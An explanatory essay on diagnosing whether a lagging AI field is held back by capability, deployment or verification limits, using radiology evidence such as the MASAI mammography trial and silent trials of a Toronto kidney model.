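# How to tell whether a lagging AI domain is held back by capability or by deployment

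## What it means for AI to be limited by capability or by deployment

In some occupations, AI systems have matched or beaten human experts on tests for years, but the experts have kept their jobs. Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans, are the best-known case. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later the United States had about 10% more radiologists, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives three reasons: the systems do worse in hospitals than on tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work alone, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

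When AI performs poorly in hospitals, it is limited by capability, and better AI would fix the problem. Reluctant insurers limit its deployment, so even a better system might go unused. There are similar disputes over self-driving cars, airline cockpits and office software. An outsider sees only that people still do the work, and has to find out whether the AI isn't good enough or something else is preventing its use.

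Whether a field lags because of capability or deployment matters to anyone forecasting AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lag caused by missing capability is evidence about how fast AI improves, and suggests that some abilities arrive later than test scores imply. If hospitals or airlines are keeping out a system that works, the lag is evidence about how fast society adopts AI, and gives a forecaster little reason to expect less of the next model. Forecasters already disagree about adoption, a dispute that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) labels the "diffusion crux". If they misread the cause of a lag, they will revise their estimate of AI progress when they should revise their estimate of adoption, or the reverse.

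### Three states a field can be in

A system is *capability-limited* when it cannot yet do the task at the required performance under real conditions. *Required performance* means the accuracy or safety, over the whole range of real cases, at which the system could replace the human. A system is *deployment-limited* when it can perform that well, but rules, liability, cost, habit or the work of integration keep it out of use. It is *verification-limited* when it may perform that well but nobody can yet show it, an intermediate state that people often mistake for one of the other two.

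Deployment limits are common in the history of technology. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) reviews the research on them, starting with Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread divides adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Most failures come in the last two stages, after an organisation has decided to adopt. Related work holds that a superior technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in a prepared organisation. So if many firms can buy the same model but only some get value from it, the model's ability cannot be the whole explanation. This rough check works only if the firms give the model the same task, which they often do not.

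The verification-limited state predates modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, separated the problem of building software that meets a safety requirement from the problem of gaining confidence that it does. Their main example was the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But testing cannot establish reliability anywhere near that level. In one command-and-control system they examined, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time and 1,054 units after 74,364, so nearly twelve times the testing brought less than four times the reliability. Engineers find and fix the faults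 that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Other kinds of evidence, such as records of good engineering practice, raise the level that engineers can validate, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this evidence does not solve the problem. They wrote about conventional software, but their argument also applies to learned systems because it depends on how little engineers can find out from a system that seldom fails.

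*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) describes a "capability–deployment verification gap" at companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for software engineering. Part of this gap is "qualification absence", which means that firms have no automated way to check, at scale, that an agent's output does what its user intended, so a human reviewer still has to approve it.

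A single case can involve more than one kind of limit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether one pilot could fly an airliner through the cruise while the other slept. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed this, arguing, according to EASA, that existing cockpit automation allows it. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported in June 2025 the agency's conclusion that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". That wording describes a verification limit. But the agency's concerns also include monitoring for a pilot who becomes incapacitated and the loss of cross-checks between two people, and it wants new cockpit technology as well as more research. A cockpit with no reliable way to detect that its only waking pilot is incapacitated lacks a capability. A manufacturer might call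 this a deployment limit, but of the three readings, that is the one the agency's stated reasons support least.

One way to decide such cases is to imagine removing one obstacle at a time. Capability is the limit if the first users would give the system up within months even after regulators and insurers dropped every objection. Deployment is the limit if nobody could get permission or payment for using even a system shown to be flawless. Both limits can hold at once, in which case removing only one changes nothing. A strict rule may itself reflect a capability limit, because a regulator may have written it in response to systems that failed.

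### Required performance decides the answer

Whether a system is capable enough depends on the job it has to do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable as a replacement whose work nobody checks. Coding assistants spread widely with people checking their work.

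The bar also depends on how well humans do. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the human work a surgical robot would replace is known to be quite failure-prone, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. People can still disagree about who sets the bar. If a system matches human safety but a regulator demands ten times better, the system is deployment-limited under the definitions above. Someone who agrees with the regulator will call it capability-limited. One argument for the stricter demand is that a faulty algorithm can harm many patients at once, while a poor doctor harms only their own, as Works in Progress notes in discussing malpractice insurers.

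*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, measures how the length of task a model can complete falls as the required success rate rises. METR assembled more than a hundred software tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a given rate. Drawing on this work, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that the best systems then managed tasks of just over two hours with 50% success, but only 25 minutes with 80% success. They judged even 80% too low for unsupervised use in many professions. Newer models handle far longer tasks, but the tasks they complete dependably are still much shorter than the ones they complete only sometimes.

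METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind the curve:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if a model has a horizon of 125 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, the formula gives about 10 minutes at 90% and about 36 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation and is not very reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

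METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow along a similar trend to the others, but with a delay. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, and with β unchanged, the illustrative model's successors would need about 16 months to do at 80% reliability the tasks it does at 50%, and about four and a half years to do them at 99%. Bengio and colleagues also write that health-care systems with human-level accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. Since that is about as long as the wait for 99% reliability, a four-year lag between an impressive demonstration and everyday use is, by itself, poor evidence that either capability or deployment is the limit.

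An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent on a given task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent would always complete could delegate those and keep the rest. Rabanser and colleagues tested something similar by asking 15 models to rate their own confidence after each task. Newer models had become better at telling their successes from their failures on simulated customer service, but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, far less than accuracy did. The study covers two benchmarks, with a single agent set-up for each, so it is more a reason not to infer dependability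 from accuracy scores than a measure of the whole field.

Even a long horizon at high reliability would not mean that AI can do a whole job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals. METR cites these differences among the reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Since May 2026, it has also warned that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models had begun to exceed what the test could measure, so verification was also a small limit.

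### Retrospective tests and prospective trials

A *retrospective test* scores a system on past cases whose answers are known. It is cheap, quick and easy to repeat. But the people who assemble the cases tend to leave out blurred and ambiguous ones, and the questions may have appeared in the system's training data. Nobody acts on the system's answers, so the test cannot show how users would respond to them.

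A *prospective trial* tests a system on new cases as they arrive, following a plan the researchers fixed beforehand. Bad inputs and unusual cases occur as often as they normally would, and in many trials people use the output, so the results also reflect the mistakes they make with it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may replace the system before the results appear.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between how a system performs in controlled tests and in real use the "evaluation gap". Because of this gap, a high retrospective score reveals little about why a system is not in use, since either a capability-limited or a deployment-limited system could have earned it. The diagnosis also goes out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human judgement, notes that several human advantages documented in 2023 and 2024 narrowed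 or closed while the review was being written. A field can go from capability-limited to deployment-limited in two years with no visible change in who does the work.

### Weighing the evidence

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds. If an observer starts at even odds between a capability limit and a deployment limit, then learns something four times more likely under a deployment limit, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of a deployment limit, a probability of 80%. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. The mere fact that a system is not in use has a ratio close to 1.

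Multiplying the ratios is safe only when each piece of evidence is new. Suppose the observer first learns that insurers refuse to cover a system working alone, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and then learns that hospitals have not bought it. If the hospitals stayed away because they could not get insurance, their decision was predictable from the insurers' refusal under either explanation, so the second ratio is about 1 and the answer should stay at 80%. If the hospitals also had some reasons of their own, the second ratio might be 1.5, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Counting each piece of evidence as a factor of four would give 16 to 1, or 94%, which is too high in both cases.

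Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem when their tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the lowest confidence an assessor can justify without assuming that the tests are independent. This approach is also useful for assessing AI.

Including the verification-limited state lowers the probability of a deployment limit again. Suppose the observer gives each of the three states a one-in-three chance, and the insurers' refusal has a probability of 80% under a deployment limit, 80% under a verification limit and 20% under a capability limit. Given the refusal, a deployment limit and a verification limit each have a probability of 44%. Without the verification-limited state, the probability of a deployment limit would have been 80%. An analyst has to judge these probabilities because nobody measures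 them directly. The main benefit is that the analyst must ask how surprising the evidence would be if the less favoured explanation were true.

### The kinds of evidence available

Ten kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Evidence | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective tests and prospective trials | Accuracy on old cases and on new ones | A trial may measure the person and the machine together |
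| Silent trials, or shadow mode in cars | A system's output on live cases while nobody sees or acts on it | Effects on users stay hidden |
| Disengagements and remote assistance | How often a self-driving car hands over to a person, or gets help from one elsewhere | Companies may count differently |
| Crash records | Crashes per mile with no human driver in the car | The worst crashes are too rare to count quickly |
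| Rare events | Behaviour in the long tail of events that are each rare but together common | Few examples of any one event |
| Permission to act alone | Tasks that regulators let a system do without a human | Permission may cover only a narrow task |
| Unapproved use | People using chatbots without official approval | Popularity does not prove accuracy |
| Company exits, insurance prices and investment | Where people with money at stake expect gains or losses | Money follows expected profit as well as ability |
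| Surveys of organisations | The reasons that managers and engineers give | Respondents may not know the real reason |
| Use that improves the system | Gains in ability that come from deployment itself | The two limits become entangled |

The ten rows are far from independent evidence. A regulator reads the same trials that researchers publish, an insurer looks at what the regulator decided, and a manager answering a survey may repeat what the insurer said. Disengagement counts and crash records can come from the same cars on the same roads. Agreement among several rows is stronger evidence if they agree for separate reasons.

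## Test scores and prospective trials of AI that reads X-rays and mammograms

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. According to a 2026 overview in Knowable Magazine, he expected computers to replace them within five years. In 2017 CheXNet, an AI model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Works in Progress reports that the model was free, ran on a single consumer graphics card and could classify a scan in under a second. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than ten years earlier.

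Radiology is a good first case because researchers have evaluated its AI in many retrospective tests like CheXNet's and in large prospective studies of mammography, the X-ray screening of healthy women for breast cancer.

### Why scores on old scans run high

Test sets leave out unclear cases partly because their builders need a right answer for every scan, usually one that two or three experts agree on or a laboratory result confirms. The remaining cases are mostly ones that doctors also find easy. Works in Progress cites a 2022 study in which a pneumonia algorithm performed worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. One radiologist told the magazine about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because metal leaves bright streaks in the image.

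Many test sets also come from a single hospital. Scans from one hospital share machines, kinds of patient and record-keeping, and a model can come to rely on these instead of signs of disease. Of the models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from only one. In one study, researchers trained a model to find pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital and then tried it at another, where it did substantially worse. Works in Progress puts the drop in performance for some tools at up to 20 percentage points. Part of the drop comes from avoidable errors such as overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data, and the rest comes from real differences between hospitals, including slightly different imaging equipment. By the same reasoning, a hospital that replaces its scanners may need to recheck a model that used to work there.

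A model that works in one hospital and fails in the next is held back by capability. The usual solution is to retrain it on local scans, but in the United States a retrained model needs new approval. So regulation can prolong a capability limit that engineers know how to fix.

Disease prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, distorts scores in a different way, and it does so even when the model performs exactly as well as it did in the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The share of alarms that are true depends on both, and on prevalence:

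share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Researchers often enrich a test set with diseased cases, because otherwise they would need a very large number of scans to include enough of them. As a result, a larger share of a model's alarms are true in the test than in screening, where disease is rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half of 1,000 test patients have the disease, the model flags 450 of them and 50 healthy people, so 90% of its alarms are true. If a hospital then uses the model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 995 of the 9,950 who are not. Only about 4% of these alarms are true, and a doctor has to sort through 1,040 of them to find 45 patients. For even 30% of the alarms to be true,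 the model would need a specificity of about 99%.

### Computer-aided mammography from 1998 to 2018

Mammography software had already tested well and then disappointed in use once before. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for radiologists to check. In trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists earned an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of US mammograms.

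Works in Progress describes a study of the software in ordinary practice, which analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics had adopted the software. Their doctors then performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Reviews of other studies compared the software with *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software did not increase the number of cancers found, but it led doctors to call back 10% more women for further tests. Adding a second radiologist increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

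Doctors' reactions to the software explain part of the failure. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists read mammograms with the computer's marks, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with the marks found barely half of the cancers, against 68% for those without. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean. A retrospective test of the software alone could not have revealed this. Laboratory tests may not measure the doctors well either. Another study of 27 radiologists found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy with real patients.

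This history shows that adoption can be a poor measure of capability. An insurer paid for mammogram-reading software, so three-quarters of American mammograms went through it even though it did little good. An observer in 2010 who took its wide adoption as proof of capability would have been wrong. Low adoption can similarly make a capable system look incapable.

### The Swedish randomised trial

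MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested newer software under much better conditions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of reading their mammograms. The trial ran inside the national screening programme and excluded no eligible women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports on the first 80,000 women. At that stage, only 0.2% of those who came for screening had opted out.

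In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the image first without Transpara's marks and then with them. They were supposed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

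*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the main outcome, the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and they include the ones the readers missed.

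| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ (not yet spreading) | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
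| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. About 30% of the women recalled in the AI-supported group had cancer, compared with 26% in the other group. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older computer-aided detection found 34% more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones. In MASAI, detection of both kinds rose.

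There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, with the limit set in advance at 20% more interval cancers. It narrowly met that goal, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

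The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers overall (420 against 355), although the two groups should have started with about the same number. Double reading would probably have caught many of the extra cancers at the next round. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that the AI-supported group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. But the trial covered a single round of screening, so later rounds are needed to show how much of the gain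 was early detection.

Other conditions were also favourable, since all the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. MASAI is therefore a strong test of whether AI-supported reading can work, but a weaker test of whether it will work in hospitals unlike those in southern Sweden.

Even so, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to trial leader Kristina Lång in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. She says starting is fairly easy, since in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems.

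### What a trial of AI plus doctor leaves open

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. The most useful figures for separating their contributions come from the safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which broke down the results by risk score.

The software gave its highest score, 10, to 2,875 of about 40,000 women. The radiologists recalled 416 of them, and 208 of those, or half, had cancer, compared with about one in 14 of all the women with that score. A hospital that recalled everyone with a score of 10 would have called back nearly seven times as many of these women. The software's strongest warnings went to 490 women in an extra-high-risk group. The radiologists recalled only 189 of them, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

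The software looks more capable of working alone on mammograms with low scores. Radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six of the 244 cancers in the AI-supported group. If the software had cleared these women by itself, the hospital would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed 2.5% of the cancers found at screening.

That estimate probably overstates the software's performance. The radiologists knew these mammograms had low scores, so they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers. Some women told staff about a lump or another symptom, and these reports account for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. Software given only the image would not have had that information. A silent trial comes closer to measuring what the software can do alone.

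Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, had the AI read mammograms independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms the AI scored above a threshold went to a conference of radiologists, who did not have to agree with it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the study's finding that AI alone was on par with two radiologists, and quoted the senior author, Fredrik Strand, as saying that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. Since people still chose whom to recall, the study is good evidence that AI can replace a first look at the images, but much weaker evidence about the decision that follows.

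Radiologists may also be worth keeping even when the software is better on average. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules, compared with 90% for radiologists. Langlotz argues that a radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed, because people and machines make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5% of nodules. In practice their mistakes overlap, and the 2004 mammography experiment showed that a doctor who trusts the machine can do worse than a doctor without one. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a team beats the machine alone for each system.

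Better software may not soon find more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model, apparently the one used in MASAI, on past Norwegian cases. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%. The paper notes that several competing models are nearly as accurate and suggests that they may be near an upper limit. Perhaps some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier image, in which case neither radiologists nor models could find them there.

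### How much of a radiologist's job is reading images

Works in Progress argues that radiologists would still have plenty to do even if AI could read every scan perfectly. It cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and reviewing requests for imaging.

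In a comment below the article, a reader disputes that count, saying that talking to colleagues made up only 17.8% of the time and that most of the remainder was teaching and interventional radiology (procedures such as guiding a needle or catheter by X-ray). Many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals and personal time as part of the working day. If teaching, procedures and breaks took 40% of the recorded hours (an illustrative figure), the 36% spent reading images would be 60% of the remaining time. The 36% figure is therefore probably much too low for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

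Even 60% does not translate directly into lost jobs, since faster reading can increase demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The growing number of radiologists is therefore weak evidence about AI, because it could keep growing whether or not the software was good enough.

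### The 2026 dispute over replacing radiologists now

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, America's largest public hospital system, blamed regulation for the lag. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", Katz told a forum in New York, provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*, his proposal was more modest. AI would do the first reading, of mammograms for example, and radiologists would check whatever it flagged as abnormal. This goes one step beyond MASAI, which cut the number of radiologists reading most mammograms from two to one, because under Katz's plan no radiologist would read most women's mammograms.

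David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, supported Katz, saying that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is wrong only about three times in 10,000. This sounds better than it is because breast cancer is rare. With a prevalence of 0.5%, a program that declared every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Three misses would still be a strong result, equivalent to finding 94% of the cancers. But the true number of misses could be higher if the network counts only cancers that a radiologist then spots on the same image, because that leaves out cancers that both overlooked. In MASAI, radiologists found about two cancers per 10,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, while the whole AI-supported group had more than 15 interval cancers per 10,000.

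Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, called on management to value "healers over algorithms". AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported that Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argued at a conference in April that the technology was not ready, citing hallucinations (confident false statements) and a lack of infrastructure. He also said that radiologists' pay makes up less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, so even replacing all of them would not repair its finances. He added that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist any change in the rules.

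Only the complaint about readiness concerns capability. Brunner's points about money and lobbying would apply even to flawless software, so they describe a deployment limit. Seth, a radiologist and an executive at the AI company Rad AI, describes both kinds of limit in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. Seth writes that current tools lack judgement, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when a hospital lets them work alone. Many malpractice insurers exclude such use. Seth thinks AI will probably be able to read scans on its own one day, but says this will take testing across many kinds of hospital as well as better technology.

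The dispute is weak evidence of what the software can do. Hospital executives want lower costs and radiologists want to keep their work, so both would probably have said much the same whatever its abilities. Doubts from Seth, whose company sells AI, count for slightly more, though a company whose tools assist radiologists also has reason not to alarm them. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final MASAI paper, had less at stake in New York. Two months before Katz spoke, Gommers said in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because its method still needs at least one radiologist.

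### General-purpose models

Most of the tools described so far look for one or a few diseases on one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A prospective study of four commercial chest X-ray systems found little benefit from such tools. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that the systems saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case, left accuracy unchanged and increased false positives.

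General-purpose models that handle both images and text could draft a whole report, removing the need for a separate tool for each disease. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, one institution used such a model with live patients to draft reports for all its plain X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, and radiologists finished their reports faster with it.

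In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent trial. They further trained Janus-Pro, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nearly 400,000 chest X-ray images, then tested it on 296 new patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one starting from the AI's draft and the other from scratch, and a senior radiologist revised and approved the final version. The junior radiologists averaged 121 seconds per report with the draft and 148 without it, and experts rated the quality of the reports written with it slightly higher (4.36 against 4.12).

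In the same study, a panel of experts compared the AI's unedited drafts with the junior radiologists' own reports. At least three panel members preferred the AI's version in 30% of cases. In a separate retrospective test against reports that hospitals had issued, the figure was 15%. Extra training raised Janus-Pro's quality score in that test from 1.57 to 3.22. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.70, but it is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

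Radiology's Last Exam, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests newer models retrospectively on deliberately difficult cases. In September 2025 every major model scored below radiologists in training. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported soon afterwards that Google's model had overtaken the trainees, with 51% against 45%, while qualified radiologists scored 83%. The 2026 version also takes account of a model's confidence and lets it answer that it does not know. The Decoder reported that radiologists earned 989 of 2,000 possible points on this version and the best of 16 models earned 758. The two versions are scored differently, so the gaps between radiologists and models cannot be compared. The exam probably understates how well models would do on routine scans, whereas the test sets used for CheXNet overstated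 its performance.

Prospective trials cannot keep up with models that change this fast. MASAI enrolled its first patient in 2021 and published its main result in 2026, by which time the software had changed. Lång and colleagues planned for this by storing the trial's mammograms, so that they can run later versions on the same images and compare the results with the women's outcomes. That test would be retrospective, but it would avoid most of the faults of older retrospective tests because it would have unselected cases, a realistic share of cancers and years of follow-up.

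### Which limit the radiology evidence favours

The MASAI trial took away one of the two human readers in breast screening, and it went well. If capability were the limit, this should have led to more missed cancers, or to more false alarms with no more cancers found, as happened with computer-aided detection. The good result is perhaps four times as likely if the software can do the second reader's job as if it can't, which would lower the probability of a capability limit from 50% to 20%. If only deployment had held the software back, hospitals should have stayed away even after the trial. Swedish regions instead began to adopt the method, so the obstacle there seems to have been mainly a lack of proof (a verification limit), more than rules or habit.

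The odds are different for AI that reads all kinds of scan with no radiologist. If capability is the limit, accuracy should fall from one hospital to the next, experts should usually prefer a doctor's report to an AI draft, and general-purpose models should trail radiologists on hard cases. Researchers have found all of these. If deployment is the limit, AI working alone should match radiologists in prospective tests at many hospitals while regulators or insurers still keep it out, and neither MASAI nor the trial by Bai and colleagues tested that. But much of the unfavourable evidence comes from narrow or outdated software, so it deserves modest weight, perhaps 2 to 1 in favour of a capability limit, which would turn even odds into a 67% probability. Katz's proposal to let AI clear low-risk mammograms falls between these two cases. The MASAI figures make it plausible, but the software never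 cleared a woman on its own in that trial, so the proposal is best described as verification-limited until someone tests that.

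## Silent trials in hospitals and shadow mode in cars

In MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial could not show exactly what the software would have done alone. A *silent trial* can show this without putting patients at risk. The hospital runs a system on its live data, producing an answer for each new patient as scans or test results arrive. The staff treating the patient never see the answer. Researchers store it and later compare it with what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

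*Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for silent trials, including "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial". Tesla calls its version for cars "shadow mode". A silent trial includes the blurred scans and unusual patients that test sets leave out. But like a retrospective test, it can't show how doctors would respond to the system's answers.

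### The Toronto kidney model

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran silent trials of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys when urine does not drain properly. Some cases clear up by themselves and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation or a catheter. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate the probability that a kidney has an obstruction requiring surgery.

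In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues first tested the kidney model on a fifth of their original data. They measured accuracy mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.90.

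From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. Its AUC fell to 0.50 on 523 kidney scans. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, though only 136 were.

The researchers considered three explanations: the new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Adding the child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the usual preparation steps did not remove the difference. When the team saved the prepared images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

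That figure came from the same scans the team had used to find the fault, so it may have been too favourable. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model on all the data collected so far and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91. The model flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly identified 54% of the others as unobstructed.

The model was capability-limited in 2020, but changing the file format fixed most of the problem, so the failure was not a sign that AI struggles to assess kidneys. After a failed silent trial, it is worth finding out how hard the problem was to fix.

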